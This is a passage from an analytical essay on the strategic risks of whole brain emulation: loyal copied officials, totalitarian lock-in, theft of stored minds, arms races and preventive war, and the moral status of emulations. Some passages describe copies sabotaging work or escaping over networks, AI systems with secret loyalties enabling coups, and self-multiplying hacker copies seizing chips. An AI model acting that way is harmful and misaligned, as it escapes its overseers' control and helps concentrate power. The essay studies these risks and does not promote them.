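Hanson's last objection is that contracts, property rights and trade would achieve most of the same gains. Before the engineer is copied, she can agree that the copy will start with certain resources and will end when it can no longer pay to live. Farmers have long faced a similar threat, since those who could not produce enough food starved. Emulated workers would need property rights in any case, to stop copies of other people from robbing or enslaving them. Applying the same rules among copies of one person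 would cost little extra.

Much of this dispute is about how a copy behaves once she exists. The engineer may sign the contract in good faith, and her copy may regret it fifty minutes into a one-hour life. An operator who controls the chips doesn't need her devotion to stop the program, but until then he needs her not to work slowly, spoil the results or escape over the network. Contracts are enough when he can easily check the work, as with bridge calculations, but devotion is worth more in spies, bodyguards and police officers, whose work is harder to check.

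The two also make different assumptions about how much a worker has to learn on the job. Restoring a copy to a saved state erases what she has learned since then, along with any change in her loyalties. One tested state might stay useful for years if the work hardly changes, but if the work changes every month, the operator has to save and test a new state every month. Testing costs almost nothing per worker if he runs a million copies, but could be prohibitively expensive if he runs ten. Hanson's objections therefore apply better to varied and inventive work than to guarding, inspecting and processing forms, which make up a good deal of what governments do.

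Neither writer has direct evidence. Hanson's pattern of weak loyalty on large scales comes from organisations whose members nobody could copy, test a thousand times or restore, so it provides little evidence of how hard it would be to secure loyalty with those tools.

### What competition could remove

In "The Future of Human Evolution", a 2004 essay that Shulman draws on, Nick Bostrom had raised the more general worry that competition among emulated people could remove traits we value if those traits give no competitive advantage. In one of his scenarios, people gradually replace their own abilities with specialised mental services. Someone rents an arithmetic module to do her accounts, then a language module to put her thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module to manage her life. If the modules work well without being conscious, the economy could keep growing with no conscious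 beings left to enjoy it. In Bostrom's other scenario, minds remain conscious but spend all their time on drudgery, because anyone who stops for music, friends or jokes falls behind.

Selection of this kind requires minds that differ, copies that inherit the differences, and resources that go to whoever earns most. Emulation would provide the first two and could make the process very fast. Suppose a lineage that never takes holidays starts as one in a million of the population and grows 1% more than the rest in each round of copying. It would match the rest in number after about 1,400 rounds. That would take about 35,000 years with human generations of 25 years, but about 27 years with one round of copying a week.

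The argument also assumes that leisure and consciousness are net disadvantages. Selection will keep leisure if rested minds do better work, and consciousness if a brain needs it to do difficult work. Consciousness looks safer than leisure, at least at first. If the engineer's experiences depend on how her brain processes information, an accurate emulation will have them too, and nobody could select against them until someone had learned to edit her brain without ruining her work. Leisure would be easier to eliminate, since an operator can restart her.

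Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, warns against assuming that a mind without leisure would be miserable just because we would be. Most of us would hate to work constantly and never see our families again, but someone selected for the job might not.

People who spend money on enjoyment need not die out. For example, two families might each own half of an economy. One reinvests nearly everything and its wealth grows by 45% a year, the rate in Hanson's model, while the other spends more and its wealth grows by 40%. After fifty years the second family owns only 15% of the total, but it is about 20 million times richer than when it started. It is in danger only if the first family can use its larger share to buy up something the second needs, such as hardware or land, or to change the laws that protect the second family's property. Emulated people with no savings would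 not have growing wealth to protect them.

A government could change which practices are profitable by taxing copying, limiting working hours or forbidding experiments that alter a mind's values. Shulman doubts that one country could keep such rules for long, because countries without them might grow faster and then overpower or influence the rest. How long it could keep them depends on the pace of growth. Suppose a strict country and a permissive one start with equal output. If the permissive country doubled its output every month and the strict one every two months, the permissive country would produce 64 times as much after a year. If doubling took 18 months and three years instead, it would produce 26% more after a year, which would leave time to negotiate.

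Bostrom's remedy for the loss of human values through competition was worldwide control over what evolution rewards. This would require a singleton, a single decision-making body that nobody can challenge. Shulman adds that emulations would have to create one before they dispersed into space, where no common authority could reach them all. Both therefore think that concentrating power might be the only way to avoid the loss, and Shulman thinks emulation would make it easier to concentrate power.

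### Loyal copies as a means of rule

Rulers have always depended on large numbers of people who might refuse an order. In August 1991, members of a Soviet special-forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup attempt they were meant to support collapsed within days. Shulman describes a government that avoids this problem by finding one loyal official, testing him thoroughly, and copying him up to billions of times to staff the army, the police and the bureaucracy. The government resets the copies frequently so that they don't become disillusioned. It could have one copy watching each of the other residents.

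Identical officials would have identical weaknesses. If the original would refuse to have a crowd shot, a million copies of him would all refuse at once, so the ruler would rely heavily on testers to stage that situation beforehand. Whoever controlled the saved file could also replace the entire force overnight, so the ruler would need to trust a few technicians very deeply, though he would no longer need the consent of thousands of officers.

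He would also need a great many chips. At 20,000 chips per emulation, assigning one watcher to each resident of a country of ten million would take 200 billion chips, about 5,000 times the world stock projected for the end of 2026. Even distilled imitations running on 20 chips each would need five times that stock. The copies could read reports and watch cameras as software, but would need robot bodies to patrol a street or fight. About 20 full emulations could run on 1% of the world's chips. That would be enough to put a copy of the same trusted person in charge of every ministry, though the government would still depend on human police.

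Even a few such officials could affect how long a regime lasts. In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) argues that totalitarian governments, those that try to remake the whole of human life by force, have mostly been short-lived because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. He rejects policy failure as the explanation, since Stalin and Mao were secure in power while millions starved. Their systems softened after they died. Khrushchev released most of the Soviet slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping allowed a return to something like normal life in China, and Gorbachev began reforms that he could not contain.

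Caplan therefore thinks the most dangerous technologies are those that solve the problem of succession. The real threat to a regime like the Soviet Union's comes from hidden sceptics inside the ruling party. Brain scans might expose them, drugs might make people docile, and genetic selection might prevent sceptics from being born. Life extension would avoid succession altogether by keeping the leader alive. Caplan writes that if it had existed in their time, Stalin and Mao might still be in power. Better surveillance of the public would add little, because the later Soviet leaders kept the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year.

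Emulation could do several of these things, though Caplan's chapter does not discuss it. A regime could inspect the software of candidates for promotion, or promote another copy of someone it already trusted. It could also run an emulation of the leader. It might have to, because police who are reset each morning to a saved state loyal to one ruler may refuse to serve the next. Their refusal would stop a reformer like Gorbachev, but it would also leave an orthodox successor without a police force unless someone had prepared a new saved state loyal to him.

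Even with copies, such a government would still be vulnerable to competition from other countries. In Caplan's account, officials lost faith partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A regime that shut out the world could keep its officials loyal for longer, but it would stop learning and eventually fall far enough behind for other countries to overwhelm it. Hanson's objection to a single template suggests the same weakness. A state run by one unchanging mind would keep order well but be bad at inventing anything, so it would be most secure if no freer state existed.

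For this reason Caplan regards world government as the greatest political danger, even if it begins democratically. On Econlib in 2008, he gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, using a calculation it calls highly simplified. Both figures are guesses about totalitarianism from any cause, so the risk from emulation must be smaller, and smaller still if another technology brings it about first.

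### Whether AI would supply the same means earlier

AI systems are the most obvious example of copies that could gain power, since companies already copy them in large numbers. In "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize power, because it could do the work of the soldiers and officials whose cooperation coups have always needed. They consider three routes, none of which requires scanning a brain: a head of state openly deploys AI systems loyal to himself, a developer builds secret loyalties into systems that others then use, or a small group has sole access to the most capable models.

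AI could also make such a regime last. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have since argued in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* that AGI would make it feasible to preserve detailed values perfectly, and to build institutions that competently pursue them for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* also lists AGI-enforced institutions among the developments that could fix the course of the future, along with the concentration of power and the first immortal beings. Its author thinks these developments are fairly likely within our lifetimes, but is not very confident.

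AI systems would need far fewer chips than brain emulations, so a would-be dictator whose AI could already run a ministry would have little reason to wait for brain emulation.

A ruler might later have a reason to want an emulation. Developers have to train loyalty into an AI system, and its user may not be able to tell whether the training worked or whether the system is secretly loyal to someone else. If the ruler had his brother emulated, he would have decades of evidence about how the brother behaves, although rulers have often misjudged their brothers, and with current methods the brother would have to die first. A ruler who wanted his own judgement to govern after his death, and not just his written instructions, might also trust an emulation of himself more than an AI's interpretation of what he had meant.

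### How copies could enforce treaties and limits on power

Shulman sees a hopeful use for the same abilities. Officials whose values stay fixed could uphold a liberal democratic constitution, or a ban on weapons of mass destruction, as reliably as they could serve a tyrant. They could also help governments that distrust each other to keep agreements. Suppose two states agree to limit dangerous experiments on emulated minds, and copies from one lineage run each government. Each state contributes copies to joint inspection teams that work in both countries. Each team runs inside an open-source program designed to protect it from tampering. Every member can examine the sensor feeds and has an independent way to alert the outside world to a violation.

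Governments resist close inspection today partly because inspectors learn secrets that would help an attacker. Shulman's teams could look at almost everything, because they would regularly return to a saved state and forget what they had seen. Between resets, they could send only short, public messages, which would leave little room for hidden ones. If a team could report only "compliant" or "violation" once a day, no more than 365 bits would leave the country in a year, about as much as 46 letters of text.

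This would work only if each side could trust the machines. The host country, which supplies the electricity and perhaps the chips, might show the team false camera images or run an altered version of the foreign inspectors. Publishing the program's code does not prove that a particular chip is running it. A member who can raise the alarm alone can also raise a false one, so the two states would still need a way to settle accusations. The scheme does deal with the old problem of inspectors being bribed or coming to sympathise with their hosts, because each reset would undo the effect of any bribe or friendship.

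Governments could use a similar arrangement at home. A police force made up of copies of one official would have no internal check, but a legislature could require the force to employ several lineages, each chosen by a rival party. An illegal order would then reach officers with different loyalties, any of whom could refuse it or make it public. This would restore some of the protection the public has when a ruler must rely on many different people, though only while the parties remained rivals.

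Shulman thinks that joint teams could eventually bind many superorganisms into a singleton, and that emulations would probably try to create one. Without one, each group would be under pressure to adopt any change that made its members more productive, even if it also made them more likely to go mad or abandon their values. Caplan, by contrast, warns that exaggerated fears of catastrophe could be used to justify a world government that turns out to be the catastrophe. For new technologies in general, he recommends freedom for individuals and heavy scrutiny of governments. But if Shulman is right about the labour market, leaving individuals free to copy themselves would lead to superorganisms dominating it.

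The values of the earliest copies would matter a great deal under either policy, because later groups would descend from them. Shulman advises selecting, testing and cultivating those first emulations carefully, so that what they build stays closer to human values. Selection requires more than one candidate, but if scanning is the last part of the technology to mature, there may be only one scan to copy for the first year or more. A joint inspection team would also need at least two scans.

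## How emulation could encourage theft, arms races and war

Shulman's joint inspectors could police a treaty only if nobody tampered with the computers they ran on. Eckersley and Sandberg argue that the wider danger of emulation also depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. They think emulation is comparatively safe if computing time is hard to steal, and more likely to destabilise relations between states if it is easy to steal.

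An emulated engineer needs computing time as a biological one needs food and shelter. If someone takes over the chips she runs on, she stops until somebody restarts her elsewhere. Computing time also limits the size of every emulated workforce, including armies and teams of hackers, so anyone who can steal it from a rival can enlarge their own workforce and shrink the rival's. Eckersley made a related point in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015). Today, a billionaire who leads badly will probably fail at running an organisation, however much he spends. But copies of one emulation would share a goal and need less managing, so a thousand times the resources could give them a thousand times the capacity.

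### What a thief would gain

At first, a thief would find it hard to take enough hardware unnoticed. Running a full emulation in a data centre with 100,000 chips would take up a fifth of them, and paying customers would soon complain. A distilled imitation that ran on 20 chips would take up only one in 5,000.

A stored mind is easier to steal than the chips to run it, because the owner still has the original afterwards. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, quotes Sandberg's warning that anybody with access to the system could erase or change an emulated person, or copy her without leaving a trace. The size of the file gives some protection. These are the times needed to send one mind over a network connection, assuming 2 petabytes for a full emulation and 1.6 terabytes, the memory of 20 chips, for an imitation:

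| Connection speed | Full emulation | Distilled imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 185 days | 3.6 hours |
| 10 gigabits per second | 19 days | 21 minutes |
| 100 gigabits per second | 2 days | 2 minutes |

An owner could therefore protect a full emulation from theft over the network by limiting the building's outgoing connection and watching for transfers that last for days. An employee could still carry the emulation out of the building on about 70 hard disks of 30 terabytes each, but the imitation would fit on one pocket-sized drive.

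Someone who stole an emulation of an engineer with twenty years of experience would get her skills without paying billions of dollars for a scan. If a company had been charging $95 an hour for the only emulated engineer, a pirate offering a copy of her for $30 would end its monopoly. A government might steal an emulation of a rival's best weapons designer, who would never have agreed to work for it.

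She might still refuse. The thief could then restart her from the stolen file, with no memory of the earlier attempts, and try another approach. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 63% after 100 attempts and above 99% after 500. The attempts would not be fully independent, because every copy would start with the same convictions, and someone who would never give in could refuse all 500 times. At an hour each, 500 attempts would cost $20 million in hardware with a full emulation and $20,000 with an imitation.

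A thief who threatened to delete the engineer would have little leverage if her family had a backup. He could instead threaten to mistreat the stolen copy, which would wrong her as well as put pressure on her family. But they would have little reason to pay, because he could not prove that he had kept his side of the bargain, as a kidnapper can by sending the hostage home. Even if he said he had deleted every copy, they could never be sure.

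An emulated official would be worth more to a foreign government than an emulated engineer. A stolen copy of a trade negotiator would know everything she knew when her employers last saved her. They could change her passwords within a day of discovering the theft, but the copy would still reveal how she makes decisions. The foreign government could rehearse the next round of talks with the copy hundreds of times and learn the worst deal she would accept. It could also find out which bribes and threats worked on the copy, then try them on the original. If a whole police force consisted of copies of one officer, a government could use a single stolen copy to learn how to deceive all of them.

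Shulman's method of returning workers to a saved state would limit the loss of secrets. A government could save its negotiator before she learned anything confidential and brief each new copy from papers kept elsewhere. The saved version would still contain her character and loyalties, which a thief might want even more than the secrets.

### Whether theft would feed on itself

An encrypted file is useless without its key, so a careful owner could store minds fairly safely. Running them is riskier, because the chips normally have to work on decrypted data. Eckersley said in 2015 that engineers could build computers that were encrypted at every level, but that nobody did because they were less convenient. Cloud companies often encrypted data while sending it and decrypted it on their servers. Computing on encrypted data also takes more processing, which would be hard to afford for an emulation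 costing $40,000 an hour.

An owner could divide the key so that, say, three of five officers had to agree before anyone could start a copy. Eckersley discussed such keys as a way to shut down military drones, and warned that the keys could be stolen. Divided keys would protect a stored emulation better than a running one, because an intruder could read the running emulation's data directly from the machine.

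The worst case is one in which stolen chips run emulated hackers, who go on to steal more chips. Suppose N copies are running this week, each seizes enough chips in a week to run b more copies, and defenders recover a fraction d of the stolen chips. Next week there will be

N′ = (1 + b − d)N

If b is 0.5 and d is 0.2, the number of hackers grows 14-fold in ten weeks. If defenders recover 60% of the stolen chips each week instead of 20%, the number falls to about a third of its starting value over the same period. These values are invented, but they show how a moderate change in security could make the difference between Eckersley and Sandberg's safe case and their dangerous one.

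The number of chips needed per copy matters just as much. For b to be 0.5, meaning that each hacker adds half a copy a week, each would have to seize 10,000 chips a week if a copy needed 20,000, but only ten if a copy needed 20. The first full emulations could hardly multiply in this way. Imitations that need few chips might, although ordinary AI systems running on equally few chips could already do so without a brain scan.

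### Why a rival might attack early

Suppose two states have equal economies and one of them develops emulation six months before the other. If its output doubles every month, as Hanson thinks possible, it will be 2⁶, or 64, times larger than its rival's after six months. If the rival then develops emulation and grows at the same rate, the ratio stays at 64, because both economies now double every month. Slower growth makes the same head start much less important:

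| Output doubles every | Leader's output relative to rival's | Rival's share of the combined total |
|---|---|---|
| Month | 64 times | 1.5% |
| 5 months | 2.3 times | 30% |
| 10 months | 1.5 times | 40% |
| 18 months | 1.3 times | 44% |

Shulman warns that a sufficiently large lead could let one power disarm the others. A rival that expected this might prefer to fight while the two sides were still equal. Suppose each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of combined output, and each side loses a fifth of what is at stake by fighting. If the rival attacks today, it can expect 50% minus 20%, or 30%, of what is at stake. If it waits, and peace eventually divides the stakes in proportion to strength, it can expect the share in the last column. On these assumptions, attacking is better than waiting only if output doubles faster than about every five months.

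Once the leader was 64 times stronger, nobody could make it keep a promise not to exploit its advantage. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes that great powers threatened with subjugation have sometimes started preventive wars. Groups of emulations could face the same problem. Eckersley told Open Philanthropy that groups that feared each other might have reason to attack first, and that such attacks might escalate unexpectedly. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's book, mentions possible conflicts between emulated cities, between fast and slow emulations, and between rich and poor clans.

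Researchers have studied the fear of being overtaken more closely for AGI than for emulation. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains conflicting views on what makes a race dangerous. Sarah Kreps blames a long period in which nobody knows how far a rival has got, so she thinks a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage blames speed, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe a technology can do, so war could break out if enough people thought a first strike would soon be possible, even if it was impossible.

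States could easily misjudge what their rivals were doing with emulations. A data centre running emulated accountants would look the same from outside as one running emulated weapons designers, and the designers could replace the accountants within hours. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection, say that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so closely mixed. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to see a country's economic and military secrets. Shulman's forgetful inspectors would be one answer, but they would be emulations themselves, so states could not use them to prevent a race to develop the first emulations.

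If belief in a technology makes war more likely, explaining it to governments could do harm. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, calls this a trap for people who work on AI policy, because keeping leaders ignorant also seems irresponsible. Companies that exaggerate would add to the danger. The March 2026 video of a supposedly emulated fly caused only an argument among neuroscientists, but a similar claim about a human brain might alarm a rival's defence ministry.

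Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, think a preventive war over AGI is unlikely in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one. The same might be true of emulation, because a state's lead doubles every month while it alone has the technology, but stops growing as soon as its rival has it too. The leader therefore has a reason to sabotage the rival's project, and its means of doing so grow every month.

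### What would keep a lead small

The first state to emulate a human would be very unlikely to double its output in a month. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that 1% of the world's chips could run about 20 emulations at the end of 2026. At their top speed, these would do the work of roughly 100 people, or 50 person-years in six months. A rival government could match that by hiring 100 good engineers.

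More chips would help the leader, but an advanced chip takes about three months to make, so a factory could complete only two successive production cycles during a six-month lead. Other states could refuse to sell the leader chips or manufacturing equipment, though that might provoke the conflict it was meant to prevent. These limits would be much weaker if emulation arrived after another decade of chip production, or if an emulation could run on 20 chips from the start.

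Leaks would also shorten a lead. If spies copied the scan and software after three weeks, even with monthly doubling the leader would be only about 1.6 times ahead instead of 64. Poor security can make preventive war less likely by letting rivals catch up, but it also makes it easier for them to steal computing time. A rival could count on catching up this way only if it expected its spies to succeed and already had enough chips. A leader that expected spies might also hurry to use its advantage before losing it.

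Nuclear weapons may be the best protection for the states that have them. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that once a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, the size of its economy no longer decides whether it can defend itself. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares war between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the outcome. He sees a crisis between nuclear powers as more like an auction, in which each side shows how much risk of nuclear war it will accept.

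To escape this, the leader would need either to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or to build a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to provide either, and most of his reasons apply to emulated planners too. The planners would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores, then destroy them all. A thousand emulated strategists might produce a better plan for this, but they could not rehearse it. The defender could also add decoys, keep its command systems off outside networks, or hide weapons in places that no missile shield covers.

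If each side would lose 90% of what was at stake in a war instead of 20%, then in the calculation above an early attack would be a net loss at any rate of growth. States without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally would not have the protection of nuclear deterrence. Sabotage and theft would remain possible even between nuclear powers, because few governments would risk a nuclear war over a stolen file. Nuclear deterrence also depends on attackers fearing retaliation, and Shulman questions whether emulated people would.

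### An attack that kills nine in ten of the attackers

In Shulman's example, two powers have weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first will completely destroy the other, but the victim's retaliation will kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. One power consists of emulations who care about their own survival, and the other is a superorganism.

A self-concerned emulation would face a 90% chance of death if her side attacked. If survival is all or nothing and she values peace at v, she would support the attack only if the life she would have after surviving it were worth more than 10v to her. Very few outcomes are worth that much to someone already living tolerably.

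Members of the superorganism would compare the group's prospects instead. The group deletes and replaces its members every day, so Shulman thinks losing 90% of them would be no worse than normal, provided it could rebuild. To recover, it would need to double in size 3.3 times, which would take a little over three months if it doubled monthly, or five years at the 18-month rate in Hanson's formal model. It might then control both territories, so retaliation might only delay its gains.

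Backups might also make emulations who care about themselves less afraid. If the engineer believed that a copy restored from last night's file would be her, she would see the 90% as the chance of spending time in storage and losing a day's memories. Her fear would depend on who controlled the restoration, because the surviving chips could run only one emulation in ten, and she might wait for years behind people with better connections. Biological citizens would still die permanently, so this reasoning would appeal most to a state that had few of them or ignored their wishes.

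If the attacker had prepared, at least some of its backups would probably survive. If retaliation had a 90% chance of destroying each storage site, independently of the others, the chance that at least one site survived would be 65% with ten sites and 99.5% with fifty. A superorganism descended from a single person would need only a few saved states at each site. The sites might not fail independently, though. A hostile program could corrupt all of them in advance, or retaliation against the capital could kill the only people who held the keys.

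Hardware is a weaker point in the example. Shulman expects the attacker to build new machines from the spoils of war, but in his example the first strike completely destroys the other power. Emulations live on chips, so bombs that killed them would also destroy much of the most valuable loot. Land, minerals and perhaps some power stations would remain. If retaliation also destroyed the attacker's chip factories, the surviving tenth might need years to rebuild them, and its saved members would have no hardware to run on in the meantime.

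A cyber attack that deleted the rival's emulations but left its chips running would avoid this problem. The attacker could fill the captured machines with its own copies as fast as it could load the files. Shulman's attacker therefore gains most in the world that Eckersley and Sandberg fear, where computing time is easy to steal. Nuclear weapons kept off all networks would survive such an attack, and their owners could aim them at the captured data centres.

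Shulman's example also has only two powers. In a world with more, an attacker reduced to a tenth of its strength by retaliation would face every state that had stayed out of the war. A third power that had once been its equal would be ten times stronger, at least until the attacker regrew. Other states would also know that the attacker was willing to exterminate a rival. An attack would make sense only if the superorganism could regrow before others reacted, or if no other serious power existed.

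A government facing a superorganism might therefore threaten its chip factories, power supplies and archives instead of its members. Such a threat could deter a group that didn't mind losing members, because the group would still want to be able to replace them. It would fail against a group willing to risk extinction for some further aim.

### How exposed a few computing centres would be

The Scientific American review of *The Age of Em* points out that if emulations lived in a few giant cities, as Hanson suggests, a few large bombs could kill them all. The first emulations might be even more concentrated, since a single large site could supply the 400,000 chips and about 280 megawatts that twenty of them would need.

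A single emulation would be hard to spread over a wide area because its chips have to stay synchronised. At human speed, each step of the simulation leaves about 89 microseconds for signals to travel between chips, enough time for light to cover about 18 kilometres of optical fibre. At five times human speed, only 9 microseconds remain, and light covers less than two kilometres. Better software might loosen these limits by sending signals between distant brain regions less often, but fast emulations would still be easier to bomb than a human population scattered over a countryside.

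Warning of an attack would help emulations more than it helps humans. A missile that takes 30 minutes to arrive would give an emulation running at five times human speed the equivalent of two and a half hours to think. To send her whole mind elsewhere before the missile arrived, she would need a connection of about 9 terabits per second. If she already had a backup at a distant site, she might need to send only what had changed since the last save.

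Governments could disperse, hide or harden their computing centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends such resilience for the AI industry, because a state that can survive an attack gives its rivals less reason to try one. For emulated people, however, more storage sites give thieves more targets. If each site had a 1% chance of a successful theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 10% with ten sites and about 40% with fifty. Keeping encryption keys away from the files would reduce the risk from theft but make it easier to lose access to the backups in a war.

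### Whether the research should be open

Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that emulation would be safer if its methods were public, as long as the computers that run emulations can be kept secure. They point to some arguments that this may be possible, and so tentatively favour open scientific methods and free, open-source software. They warn that openness may make emulation more dangerous if computer insecurity is deep and unavoidable.

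Developing emulation openly could keep any single state from getting far ahead. If several countries could use the same software from the start, none would need to guess what the others had, and outsiders could check the code for hidden controls. Eckersley made a similar case for AI in 2015, saying that private development at large companies risked concentrating power in a small group. He added that any benefit of openness had to be weighed against its possible harms.

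Publishing emulation software would help thieves if computers were insecure. To run a stolen copy of an engineer's mind, a thief would need chips, a brain scan and a working emulator. If the emulator were public, the thief would have to steal only the scan and access to chips. A criminal group that could not have written the software itself might then be able to run an emulated workforce on other people's machines.

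Researchers could publish their methods without publishing anyone's scan, but if each scan cost billions of dollars, open software alone would do little for countries that could not afford one. To put those countries on equal terms, somebody would have to let the whole world copy his mind, with no control over what anyone did to the copies. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* raises a separate objection, that partial results could give AI developers dangerous algorithms long before anybody completed an emulation.

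Recent evidence on computer security gives the open approach little support. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists an overall attacker advantage, easy copying and low barriers to entry among the characteristics of cyber conflict. In 2026 leading AI systems can carry out long attacks that used to need skilled people, though defenders can use the same systems to find and repair weaknesses first. Better tools do not always produce many more successful attacks, because fear of retaliation may restrain some attackers more than lack of skill does, as Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* explains. For emulation, stored minds and small amounts of computing time look hard to protect. Large blocks of chips are easier to protect because their owners would notice the loss, so open software would be least dangerous while each emulation still needed thousands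 of chips.

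## How the status of emulated people could divide societies

If a stored emulation is only a program, a thief who copies it has committed software piracy. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) says that with digital minds the same act can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking. A court trying the thief would need a view on whether the emulation has experiences. If the emulation also claimed the house of the person whose brain was scanned, the court would have to decide whether it is that person.

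### Whether an emulation would be conscious

Functionalists think that a mind depends on what its parts do, whatever they are made of. Chalmers supports this view with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace the engineer's neurons one at a time with chips that send exactly the same signals. She behaves normally throughout and says she feels fine. If chips cannot support experience, hers must either fade while she insists nothing has changed, or vanish when the surgeons replace one particular neuron. Chalmers finds both outcomes implausible. Bostrom and Shulman accept the functionalist conclusion that a sufficiently accurate emulation would be conscious.

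The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, so a simulated brain need not feel anything. Functionalists can reply that a simulated calculator really adds. The two sides disagree about whether experience is more like rain, which needs actual water, or more like addition, which any suitable machine can do.

Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, make a newer objection based on biology. They argue that only a living body, which has to keep maintaining itself against decay, can have experiences. In their example, a machine that begs for its life and a premature baby who cannot speak depend on the same power socket, and they would unplug the machine. They write about AI in general and start from a form of idealism, the view that experience is more fundamental than matter, but someone could accept their claim about living bodies without the idealism.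 If that claim is right, even a perfect emulation would feel nothing, because simulating hunger and a heartbeat does not make something alive, just as simulating a storm, in Searle's example, does not make anything wet.

Asking the emulated engineer whether she was conscious would not settle the question. An accurate emulation would say yes because the original would have, whether or not the emulation was conscious. In Caviola and Saad's survey, the median expert put the chance that conscious computer systems are possible in principle at 90%, though the sample was probably sympathetic to the idea.

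### Whether she is the same woman

Bostrom and Shulman think that a person can survive as an emulation, much as someone survives a coma. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 22 people who have an unusually strong interest in the question because they work on preserving the dead in the hope of reviving them. As a group, they rated emulation as the revival method likely to arrive first, but they were divided on whether it would really revive anyone.

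Kent compares the problem to the history of fatherhood. Before the discovery of DNA, a community might sensibly have said that a child's father was the man who acted as the father and whom others treated as such. DNA added a fact that many people now care about, though it did not refute that view. A future theory of consciousness might do the same for personal identity. For example, it might imply that a person can have only one successor, which would make a law that had recognised two copies as the same citizen look mistaken.

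### Why disagreement would be enough

People's answers would probably follow their interests. If the engineer's sister had inherited the house, she could keep it by denying that the emulation was the engineer, even if she agreed that it was conscious. The firm that runs the emulation would prefer to treat it as the engineer, so that it could advertise her experience and reputation, but to deny that it was conscious, because a conscious worker might be entitled to time off.

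People who agreed on how likely emulations are to have interests like ours could still disagree about whether it is worse to wrongly deny them rights or to wrongly grant them. Bradley and Saad argue that, on current evidence, nobody could reasonably put the chance that an emulation has such interests below 1%. At 1%, a company that deleted a million copies would cause an expected 10,000 deaths, if deletion counts as death. An opponent could answer that granting rights can also do harm, because if emulations feel nothing, any public money they receive is needlessly taken from people who do feel.

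Caviola and Saad's experts expected the public to be divided over digital minds. They forecast moderate support for basic protection from harm within ten years of the first digital mind, but limited support for full civil rights. For these questions, Caviola and Saad told them to assume that the first digital mind was a machine-learning AI. An emulation with a dead woman's voice and memories might win more sympathy, at least from people who knew her.

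The conflict could also cross borders. If one country passed a law recognising emulations as persons and its neighbour treated them as equipment, a company could send its emulated workforce to the neighbour over a data cable before the law took effect. The first country might regard this as the abduction of its citizens.

### How the first trials would have to run

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a principle of analogy for virtual animals, whose moral status is uncertain, under which researchers should assume that an emulated animal could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. BioEdge explains that mistreating a virtual mouse would then be as wrong as mistreating a real laboratory mouse. Gizmodo reports Sandberg's suggestion that virtual mice should get virtual painkillers, and adds that scientists might have to improve virtual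 surroundings that proved too dull.

The principle gives the clearest guidance when an emulation is accurate. A faulty model of a mouse may be in a state no mouse has ever been in, so real mice are a poor guide to what the model feels. A cautious team would treat every failed version as an animal that might be suffering and decide beforehand how long to let it run.

The same difficulty would arise with people. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* reports Sandberg's concern that early human emulations might in effect have brain damage, and that their makers would owe them care. If each attempt had a 5% chance of producing someone who was not in distress, a team should expect 19 failures before its first success. The team could reduce the harm by running separate brain regions first, then running the whole brain for one simulated second and checking for signs of seizure or pain before trying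 a minute.

The team would also have to decide what to do with a distressed version. It could store her in the hope of repairing her later, but that might take decades, and a bankrupt company could not keep storing her. Deleting her would certainly end the distress. BioEdge asks whether deletion is death while identical copies exist, and whether deleting copy after copy would still fail to respect the emulation's dignity. In a first trial, every version would start from the same scan, so deleting one would erase only her experiences since then. That would matter if she had spent a year talking with her sister, but it may not if she had only been confused for an hour.

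Consent would have to come before the scan. Sandberg likens destructive scanning to assisted suicide. The volunteer would also have to consider how many versions the team could start, what it could edit and when it must stop. If the emulation is the same person, she can withdraw consent like any other volunteer, so the team should ask her again as soon as she can answer. If she is someone new, the volunteer consented on someone else's behalf, as a parent does for a child, which is an even stronger reason to ask her. Someone who withdraws from an ordinary trial can go home, but an emulation could only choose to continue, be paused or be deleted.

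Sandberg also raises the possibility of a right to run in real time. An emulation running at 1/120th of human speed, like the Fudan simulation, would live through about three days in a calendar year, and a conversation that seemed to her to last ten minutes would take her sister 20 hours. Each year at human speed would cost about $350 million. A responsible team would have to secure that money before starting her, or it might have to slow her down when the grant ran out.

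### What existing law would make of her

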